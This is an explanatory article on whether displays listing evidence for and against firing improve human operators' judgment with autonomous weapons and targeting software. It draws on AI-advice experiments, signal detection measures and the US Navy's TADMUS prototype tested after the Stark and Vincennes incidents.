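# Do displays of pros and cons improve human judgment before an autonomous weapon fires?

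## What does a pros-and-cons display show before a weapon fires?

An autonomous weapon can select targets and fire on them without further human action once someone has switched it on. Many such weapons still have an operator, a person (sometimes a commander) who approves, vetoes or supervises the firing, usually from a screen. The designer decides whether the screen shows only basic data, such as the position and speed of an approaching aircraft, or also includes a recommendation to fire. A pros-and-cons display shows the reasons for and against firing, with or without a recommendation.

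Software that identifies targets makes mistakes, and an operator who sees only its verdict has little to check it against. Showing the reasons for and against the verdict might expose a mistake, but it might also use up time the operator does not have or make a bad verdict look well considered. No published trial has settled whether these displays improve judgment with a modern autonomous weapon, so the evidence has to come from naval air-defence screens, targeting simulations, experiments on military personnel, civilian studies of AI advice and the record of real operations.

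### One contact, from detection to firing

Military writers call the steps that lead up to an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the steps that a machine can take over (CNAS, 2021). It can acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. Firing on a chosen target is called the engagement.

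In an invented example, an air-defence battery is guarding an airfield when its radar detects an object 25 kilometres away, which the computer logs as contact 41. Successive radar returns give its track. It is flying straight at the airfield at 185 kilometres an hour, 900 metres up, and is about eight minutes away. The software compares the track with stored profiles and labels the contact an attack drone, but it could also be a light aeroplane with a broken transponder, the device that answers a radar query with an aircraft's identity. An alert sounds, a symbol appears on the screen, and the computer calculates that contact 41 will come within missile range, at 15 kilometres, in a little over three minutes.

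The operator's role in this sequence varies. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz distinguish three positions, which Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes. With a human in the loop, the machine identifies contact 41, then waits for the operator's approval before firing. With a human on the loop, the battery fires when the contact comes into range unless the operator vetoes the shot. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of an anti-missile battery, which would be useless if it had to wait for human reactions. With the human out of the loop, the machine picks the target and attacks, and anyone at a screen can only watch. The Pentagon uses similar categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches its "semi-autonomous" weapons to a human in the loop and its "operator-supervised"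 weapons to a human on the loop.

The positions differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. The missile is fired at contact 41 if the operator is on the loop, but not if the operator is in the loop. An operator in the loop therefore needs grounds to fire, while an operator on the loop needs grounds to stop, and has only three minutes to get them. The operator on the loop may also have been watching a quiet screen for hours. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that people in supervisory roles cannot sustain constant attention and that designers should not expect them to.

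When humans are out of the loop, nobody reads a display before the weapon fires, so its design makes no difference. People decided earlier which types of target, areas and time limits to allow, but not whether to attack the specific contact. Just Security gives the example of the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no radio link to an operator.

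### When an autonomous weapon works like decision support

An autonomous weapon that its crew has set to wait for approval acts, while it waits, like a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and presents assessments, options or recommendations to a person who decides. The difference between the two can be just a choice of mode. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the Patriot air-defence missile system as having a manual mode, in which the operator carries out the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Both modes use the same hardware.

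Company policy or military doctrine can have the same effect as a switch. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, could run a whole mission unaided. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

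Writers disagree about what to call a weapon in this state. For Puscas, a system that finds a target and presents it to a person who decides is not autonomous as such and only has some autonomous functions. But a Patriot in manual mode is still an autonomous weapon under a definition based on capability, like the one at the start of this section. The Pentagon's definitions may also change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive that contains them. The label matters little for display design, because the operator's task at the moment of approval is the same under either name. That similarity is the main reason to think that experiments on decision support apply to autonomous weapons at all.

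Lessons from decision-support systems apply imperfectly to autonomous weapons. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision, so a false identification can lead straight to an attack. A false identification by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Decision-support systems are also used throughout the targeting process, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards, while autonomous weapons are used only at the execution stage. A planner with a target list may have hours to look at the evidence, but the operator facing contact 41 has minutes. A crew can also switch a weapon out of its approval mode, and then nobody has to review the display before the weapon fires.

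Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever the software recommends. If they are right, requiring an operator's approval is not enough to protect people. Protection then depends largely on whether the screen gives the operator any grounds for refusing.

### Four ways to show contact 41

The simplest option is a status display, which shows what is known and leaves the choice of action to the operator. For contact 41, it would show a symbol on a map with speed, height, course and distance, and a note that the transponder has not replied. Puscas uses a standard account of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A status display mostly helps with the first. The operator has to work out alone that the contact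 might be a drone and that it will arrive in eight minutes.

A recommendation display, called a command display in older papers, names an action or ranks several. The shortest version would read "Engage: attack drone, 87 per cent", which is quick to read but hard to question. The 87 per cent could mean that 87 of every 100 similar contacts in testing turned out to be drones, or it could be a raw classifier score that nobody has checked against outcomes.

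The longer form of display ranks the operator's options. For contact 41, the first might be a missile in three minutes. The second might be the airfield's guns, which reach four kilometres and could open fire in about seven minutes, and the third might be jamming the contact's navigation. Each line would give the option's cost and chance of success. The operator can then compare ways of attacking the contact, but can compare attacking with waiting only if the designer put "hold fire and keep calling on the radio" on the list.

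The pros-and-cons display would look something like this:

| Contact 41: is it an attack drone? | |
|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | No reply to transponder queries. Flying straight at the airfield. No flight plan on file. |
| Contrary evidence | Track began near a civilian airstrip. Steady at 900 metres, while most attack drones in this sector come in below 300. |
| Missing data | No camera picture, because of cloud. No answer yet from civil air-traffic control. |
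| Assumptions | The file of flight plans is up to date. The radar placed the start of the track correctly. |

The table omits speed because 185 kilometres an hour is equally plausible for a drone and a light aeroplane. An entry is useful only to the extent that hostile and harmless contacts differ on it. If 95 of every 100 attack drones fail to answer a transponder query, compared with 5 of every 100 light aeroplanes, a drone is 19 times as likely to stay silent, so silence is strong evidence of a drone. Flying straight at the airfield is weaker evidence than it seems, since light aeroplanes fly to airfields too.

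Even with strong evidence, an operator needs to know how common each kind of aircraft is. If light aeroplanes outnumber attack drones in this sector by 19 to 1, the silence only makes the two equally likely. The table leaves out that ratio, as a real one easily might, and an operator who counts three items in the first row against two in the second could be badly misled.

"Pros and cons" can also refer to either a contact's identity or the consequences of firing. The table concerns identity, specifically whether contact 41 is what the software takes it for. A display about consequences might weigh wreckage falling on a village against damage to the airfield. Even when a contact is certainly hostile, shooting it down at that spot can be a bad decision. Evidence that a display helps people with one of these questions doesn't show that it helps with the other.

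### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Puscas calls an operator's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and describes mismatches as over-trust or under-trust. But trust is a state of mind, and experimenters mostly have to go by what operators do, so terms for reliance are more useful.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the software wrongly labels contact 41 a drone and the operator accepts the label and fires. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when contact 41 really is a drone but the software doesn't flag it, and the operator lets it approach even though its track is on the screen. A pros-and-cons display can do little about omission errors, at least if the software draws up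 a table only for the contacts it has flagged.

The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. An operator who has just had a false alarm might dismiss a correct warning about contact 41 and lose an aircraft on the ground. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

That last standard is hard to meet. Suppose the software judges 95 of 100 contacts correctly and the operator, working alone, judges 80 correctly. An operator who always follows the software makes 5 mistakes instead of 20, so following it is a sensible policy, and one wrong shot under that policy does not prove automation bias. To do better than the software, the operator has to spot which 5 cases it got wrong, and that takes information the software lacked or weighed badly. A row of contrary evidence could supply that information.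 But the same software, reading the same sensors, will often fill in the row, so an error in the verdict may well appear in the reasons too.

### What the Maven Smart System shows

The best-documented targeting screen now in use belongs to the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. The data company Palantir builds Maven, which is a decision-support system and not a weapon. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

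The fullest public account of the screen is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Maven combines data from many sources (179 at Cooper's command in 2024) on one map. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and mark potential targets with yellow boxes. Analysts can check and confirm the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft and other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a similar demonstration, in which Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow and gives a commander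 options.

In the terms used for contact 41, this is a status display combined with a ranked list of options. The constraints on the list are reasons not to use a particular aircraft, because it is too far away or low on fuel, rather than reasons not to strike. The user has already picked the target when the list appears, and no public description mentions an option not to strike it.

Some of what Maven shows could still count against striking. CSIS notes that the interface includes the locations of civilian populations and friendly forces. This is status information, which becomes a reason to hold fire only if the user notices it and draws that conclusion. Analysts can reject a detection when they check the AI's labels, though CSIS describes no panel explaining why a label might be wrong. Other objections come from people and documents. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does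 for CENTCOM* describes a planning sequence in which intelligence staff keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. Maven also includes a language model that users can question in ordinary words, so an analyst could presumably ask it for the case against a target, but nobody has publicly described that as a routine step.

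Adding a row of contrary evidence alone would not be enough. Defense One reports that an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off from it years earlier, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. A list of contrary evidence drawn from the agency's records would probably have been blank. A row of assumptions that included the date when someone last checked the building's use would have been more likely to reveal the error.

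According to public demonstrations, company documents and interviews, Maven helps its users compare ways to strike. The classified screens may show more.

### Has anyone put one on an autonomous weapon?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone fitting a pros-and-cons display to an autonomous weapon or running a trial of one. The closest precedent is the US Navy's Basis for Assessment display, a prototype for air-defence crews that listed evidence for and against a threat.

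Published descriptions of autonomous weapons' screens don't include a full display of pros and cons. Anduril's account of the Altius, as Just Security reports it, covers who makes the final decision but not what the operator sees beforehand. Drawing on an interview with the human-factors researcher Ming Hou, Puscas describes a hypothetical exchange in which the operator enters a target's coordinates and the weapon's computer returns its own, along with assessments such as the likely collateral damage. Such an interface would show the operator one important reason against firing. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Puscas quotes, calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet those requirements with only an "Engage"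 light, without showing any reasons for or against firing.

Puscas also thinks dashboards that reveal part of an AI system's reasoning are worth pursuing, though they add complexity that can weaken human control. These dashboards are not yet pros-and-cons displays. For example, one that highlights the features that led the software to call contact 41 a drone shows the operator only the first row of the table.

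## How can one tell whether a display has improved judgment?

A display improves an operator's judgment if the operator approves attacks on more hostile contacts without approving attacks on more harmless ones, or spares more harmless contacts without missing more hostile ones. Checking this requires knowing what each contact really was, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in war. Speed, confidence, trust and approval rates are much easier to record, but any of them can rise while judgment stays the same or gets worse.

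### Why the easy measures mislead

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for people who check the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own. The screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the bottom row of the table for contact 41. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If the study had measured only time and confidence, the screen would have appeared to improve judgment.

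Speed matters in air defence because a correct decision about contact 41 is useless once the aircraft has reached the airfield, but a fast decision can still be a bad one. Confidence is no more reliable than speed as a sign of good judgment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an agent often reported high confidence after missing a defect that gave no visible sign, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct them.

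People can lose trust in software while performing just as well with it. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images of the seabed for threats, with software highlighting possible targets. As they tired, their accuracy with the software did not drop, but they trusted it less, even though it behaved the same way throughout.

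People can also keep trusting a system as it fails. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students an AI that classified heart sounds, then reduced its accuracy in four stages from 90 per cent to zero. Trust ratings fell by about a tenth. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing a decline before the researchers asked about it directly.

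Approval rates alone also don't show whether judgment has improved, because the right rate depends on how accurate the software is. Approving 90 per cent of recommendations may be too cautious if the software is very accurate and reckless if it is poor. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice.

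### The four outcomes of advice

To judge an approval, one has to know whether the advice was right. If the software recommends firing on contact 41, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (it is a drone) | Correct use: the battery fires on the drone | Under-reliance: the drone gets through |
| Advice is wrong (it is a light aeroplane) | Over-reliance, a commission error: the battery fires on the aeroplane | Correct rejection: the aeroplane flies on |

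Percentages calculated from this table can mislead if they use the wrong denominator. If the software is wrong about 5 contacts in 100 and the operator accepts its advice on all 5, the operator has made commission errors on only 5 per cent of contacts but has caught none of the software's mistakes.

Accepting advice doesn't prove that an operator relied on it, either, because an operator who had already decided that contact 41 was a drone would have approved the shot anyway. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having participants decide alone, see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differed. They score separately how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice.

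In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a decision before seeing advice and could revise it afterwards. This procedure suits a simulator better than a real air-defence post, where an operator with three minutes may not have time to decide twice. Deciding first may also change how people treat the advice.

A deeper objection to grading people by these outcomes is that nobody knows at the time whether the advice is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up following the machine too often or too rarely overall with following it in the wrong cases.

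In the earlier example, the software judges 95 contacts in 100 correctly and the operator judges 80 correctly. Suppose both are right about 78 contacts and both are wrong about 3. They disagree about the other 19, where the software is right about 17 and the operator about 2. An operator who follows the software on all 19 makes 95 correct decisions. One who rejects its advice on only the two contacts it got wrong makes 97, while one who rejects it on only two that it got right makes 93, which is worse than using the software alone. These last two operators have the same approval rate, so that rate can't show whether an operator improves on the software's decisions.

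Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with the best anyone could do with the same information, so an operator who has no way to spot the two bad cases is not marked down for following the software on all 19. By that standard, telling operators how accurate the software is might correct how often they follow it. A list of contrary evidence would have to help them pick out the two bad cases, which is harder. It could also raise the total above 97 if it exposed any of the three mistakes that the software and the operator shared.

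### Sensitivity and threshold

A status display gives no advice to accept or reject, so comparing it with a recommendation display requires a measure that works for both. Signal detection theory provides one based on two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile contacts that the operator approves for engagement, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless contacts that the operator approves.

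The theory assumes that every contact gives the operator some amount of evidence of hostility. Hostile contacts give more on average, but both kinds scatter around their averages in a bell curve, and the curves overlap. The operator approves any contact whose evidence passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.80) is about 0.84, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about -1.28. An operator who cannot tell hostile from harmless at all has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d' is 0.

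In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. The same operator assesses them all with the original display and with two possible replacements, A and B.

| Display | H | F | Hostile contacts approved | Harmless contacts approved | d' | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 40 | 95 | 2.12 | 30% |
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 45 | 190 | 2.12 | 19% |
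| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 45 | 95 | 2.56 | 32% |

With display A, the operator stops five more hostile contacts but also approves 95 more attacks on harmless ones. Counting only the hostile contacts would make this look like progress, but d' has not changed, so the operator is no better at telling the two apart and is approving attacks on less evidence. An order to be less strict could have produced the same result with the original display. With display B, the operator stops the same five additional hostile contacts without approving more attacks on harmless ones, so sensitivity has improved. Even so, about two in three approvals are wrong, because harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1.

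Accuracy alone would be a poor way to choose between these displays, because an operator who never approved anything would be right on 95 per cent of contacts while letting every attacker through. That score is higher than the operator's accuracy with the original display (89.5 per cent), A (80.5 per cent) or B (90 per cent).

A lower threshold can be reasonable. Display A leads to 95 extra wrong approvals and 5 extra attackers stopped, or 19 wrong approvals for each attacker stopped. That is worthwhile only if letting an attacker through is more than 19 times as bad as approving an attack on a harmless contact. Commanders could reasonably set a different threshold for a ship under missile attack than for an airfield beside a civil air route. The danger is that a new display shifts the threshold without anyone deciding to change it.

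An experiment with word puzzles suggests that an AI recommendation can lower the amount of evidence people require before saying yes without significantly changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The three groups that saw a recommendation, with or without supporting material, said "present" on less evidence than people working alone. A group that could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 for the group that saw only a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups, so a study that reported accuracy alone would have missed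 the shift. We can't infer from laypeople solving word puzzles how far an operator's threshold would move, but the result is a good reason to measure it.

The same arithmetic can describe how people treat advice, with correct advice as the signal to detect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to distinguish how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice in general. In that model, readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the AI is less accurate.

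The simple formula for d' assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d' can change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can check this assumption by asking operators how sure they are of each decision, then calculating H and F at several levels of certainty.

### What a fair trial compares

A trial needs results for the operator alone, the machine alone, and the operator with each kind of display. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, people using an AI scored about 81 per cent while the AI alone was 90 per cent accurate. As the AI deteriorated, people using it did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. Without the unaided results, those later stages would suggest that human oversight was a success. If the AI's own results were missing instead, the AI would seem only to have hindered people.

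Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people with the AI outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than people working unaided. Guo and colleagues use a stricter baseline, which is the performance of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. If operators with a pros-and-cons display do better than unaided operators but worse than the software alone, the result does not show that their review adds accuracy, though there may be other reasons to keep a person in charge.

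The comparison between displays also has to be fair. If the pros-and-cons display includes a camera picture that the status display lacks, nobody can tell whether the layout or the picture helped. Operators need the same time limit with each display, and researchers should assign the displays at random.

A trial has to include wrong advice, and researchers should report those cases separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did so for 122 low-confidence questions. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. So if most of the advice in a trial is right, average accuracy can rise substantially even when people catch almost none of the AI's errors.

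Some hostile contacts should also appear without any alert, or the trial cannot detect omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, could not measure these errors because it included no such contacts. The choice of participants matters too. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and 7 used a simulated AI.

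Experiments are expensive, which makes a checklist a tempting alternative. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses this choice for the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems but raises the same problem. An auditor can quickly confirm that a supervisor has been warned about automation bias and has a stop button. Finding out whether the supervisor catches errors takes an experiment, and it is unclear how often to repeat it as software and staff change.

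### Why rare errors are hard to study

If the software is wrong about 5 per cent of contacts, an operator who handles 40 contacts in a trial will see about two mistakes. At 1 per cent, two operators in three would see none. Researchers can get more data by making the machine fail more often, as Benk and Miller did with an AI that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. But participants who meet frequent errors may become more suspicious than an operator whose software has worked for months.

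People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to this effect too.

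*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity (d') did not reliably change. The shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Still, a weapons trial in which half the contacts are hostile would probably make operators look readier to fire than they would be on a watch where hostile contacts are rare. The trial's estimate of d' should carry over to such a watch better than its hit and false-alarm rates.

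Immediate feedback can also distort a trial. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Real operators may wait weeks for that information or never get it.

Testing at realistic rates therefore requires very large trials. In the example above, even 1,000 contacts per display include only 50 hostile ones, and a difference between 40 and 45 hits could easily be due to chance.

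### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Hits and false alarms can be used to score judgments about a contact's identity, because contact 41 either is a drone or isn't, but not judgments about the consequences of firing. The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no set of correct answers for how much harm is excessive.

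Experts do not supply a correct answer either. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule in *Unreliable Protection*. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in law and ethics, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. Both the experts and the officers disagreed widely among themselves about the number. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

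Besides agreement, the study measured whether people responded to the factors that ought to matter and whether they resisted biases. Experts and officers responded well to relevant factors, even though they disagreed about the number. A trial of a consequences display could use the same tests, for example by doubling the expected civilian deaths in a scenario and seeing whether operators become less willing to fire. Agreement between operators would be weaker evidence, because a display that recommended a casualty limit could produce agreement simply by getting everyone to accept the same figure.

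## How did the first displays of evidence for and against firing perform?

The US Navy built its evidence display after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi jet but did not fire, because their commander did not believe it was a threat. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

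In signal detection terms, the Stark's commander missed a hostile contact and the captain of the Vincennes raised a false alarm. A lower threshold for firing might have saved the Stark but made another false alarm like the Vincennes's more likely, so the Navy needed to improve its officers' sensitivity, their ability to tell hostile contacts from harmless ones.

### Two readings of the Vincennes

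Many accounts of the Vincennes describe officers working under severe stress with inadequate screens. The captain had about three minutes to decide. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner's altitude as a number, so to tell whether it was climbing or diving, the crew had to remember earlier readings and compare them. The system also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and gave the old number to another aircraft, so a crew member who looked up the old number could have read the wrong plane's altitude.

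The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a less forgiving reading, that the crew had the right data but went with what they expected to see. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. But people in the combat information center, where the crew directs the ship's weapons, reported a descending aircraft and a military code. Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the task might have led them to distort the data without realizing it.

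If the problem was that nobody could easily see the trend in altitude, a pros-and-cons display that listed "climbing" as evidence against firing might have saved the airliner. But if the crew disregarded the data because of what they expected, they might have disregarded that word too.

### What the Navy built

After the two incidents, the Office of Naval Research sponsored a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its early simulator tests found support for both readings. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Clearer screens could help prevent these mistakes. But officers also kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of what they learned later, which is harder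 to fix with a better layout.

The designers did not want commanders to weigh the pros and cons of their options during a fight. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, considered the textbook procedure for doing so unrealistic for rapid decisions and unlike the way experts work. In that procedure, a person lists every option, chooses and weights the criteria, scores each option on each criterion and adds up the results. Experienced officers mostly recognize a type of situation and recall the response that fits it. An analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite found that 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was going on involved matching features to past experience, while 12 per cent involved building a story to explain events. Officers chose 94 per cent of their actions by recognizing which tactic the rules of engagement called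 for.

The prototype's evidence list therefore dealt with what a contact was and left out the costs and benefits of shooting it down. It was one of six modules, which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (1996), describe:

| Module | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The contact's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, and the software's assessment of it |
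| Track history | A graph of the contact's path, with the reach of its weapons and of the ship's own |
| Response manager | The planned actions, the earliest and latest useful time for each, and which ones the crew had already taken |
| Basis for Assessment | The evidence for and against the software's assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing how well the contact fitted a typical threat or non-threat |
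| Track priority list and alerts | All important contacts in order of urgency, with the latest alert on each |

The first three modules filled the top half of the screen and were for quick decisions about whether to shoot. Basis for Assessment was in the lower half, for officers who had time to examine a contact in more detail.

### How Basis for Assessment worked

Basis for Assessment closely resembled the table for contact 41. It gave the software's assessment of a contact, such as "threat" or "non-threat", followed by the supporting evidence, the counter-evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Morrison and colleagues add that it listed what was unknown. Officers could also see how well the same data supported alternative assessments.

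The displays included the assumptions partly to help commanders decide what to do next. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, an officer may have to assume it is armed. A commander who sees that assumption listed can send a friendly aircraft to check.

The layout follows a theory that the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed from research on jurors. According to the theory, people build a causal story to explain evidence that is incomplete or contradictory. The Navy's version has one story for each possible conclusion. Each story has to account for every fact, with an assumption added wherever a fact does not fit.

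For contact 41, the attack-drone story easily explains the silent transponder and the straight course towards the airfield, but it assumes that someone launched the drone from beside a civilian airstrip and set it to fly unusually high. The light-aeroplane story explains the airstrip and the height, but it assumes a broken transponder and a missing flight plan. An officer who sees both stories can compare their assumptions, but one who has built only the drone story may not notice that it has any.

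Hutchins and colleagues expected this display to reduce several biases. People tend to form only a few explanations from the earliest data and find it hard to add more when contradictory data arrive. Confirmation bias makes them favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Availability bias makes an explanation seem likely because examples of it come easily to mind. An attack might have come easily to mind for the crew of the Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The designers also hoped to limit framing effects, in which the way a situation is first presented affects how people interpret everything that follows.

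Some evidence supported these hopes. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath in which trained air-defence personnel showed confirmation and availability biases in their normal duties. They also cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin of Army intelligence analysts, whose confirmation bias shrank when displays explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions.

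But if people use assumptions to explain away evidence that doesn't fit a story they already believe, as the story theory suggests, a screen that supplies the assumptions could make this easier. An officer convinced that contact 41 is a drone might read "launched from beside a civilian airstrip" and think that a clever enemy would launch from there.

### The trial with eight crews

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the prototype with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information center. They focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who work together on air-defence decisions. Each team completed four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous contacts, two with only its usual displays and two with the prototype as well. Across the 32 runs, the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

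Early, midway and late in each scenario, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Officers using the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. There was little difference at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

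Those are real gains for a crew in the Stark's position, but we can infer much less from them about a crew in the Vincennes's position. The paper does not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams wrongly engaged. It gives something like a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, so a general increase in readiness to act could have produced the same improvement.

The researchers had also predicted that officers with a better grasp of the situation would wait longer before taking provocative actions, such as warning an aircraft by radio or illuminating it with radar. They found no difference in how many threatening contacts the teams warned or illuminated. Several of their experts argued that these actions were a poor measure, because a commander might reasonably avoid provoking some contacts. The result is therefore only weak evidence, since taking either more or fewer of these actions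 could reflect good judgment.

The paper's abstract also reports that teams communicated significantly less often to clarify the tactical situation, but the detailed results are more mixed. Officers and their teams exchanged less sensor data aloud and spent less time connecting one piece of data with another. The share of talk spent on clarification did not differ, although fewer clarifications concerned speed, altitude and electronic identification. This probably means that the officers were reading basic facts from the screen instead of asking for them. That is useful in a busy control room, but a good status display might achieve it without any list of evidence.

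### Did the evidence list itself help?

The trial can't isolate the effect of Basis for Assessment, because every team that had it also had the other modules. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to assess the modules separately. The gains could have come from the priority list, which pointed officers to urgent contacts, or from the response manager, which reminded them what to do and when. The evidence list could even have done harm that the other modules made up for.

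Observers checked once a minute whether each officer was attending to the prototype, and on average officers were doing so in 66 per cent of checks. Both kinds of officer mostly used the modules in the upper half of the screen, not Basis for Assessment. That module could still be useful even if a commander might need it for only one contact in a whole watch, because that contact could be an airliner.

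The officers said that the module gave them important information that existing systems did not make readily available, and that it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues write that the module reduces the likelihood of such attacks, but their evidence is these ratings, not a count of mistakes. They also suggest that it would be particularly valuable to less experienced officers, although all eight teams in the trial were experts.

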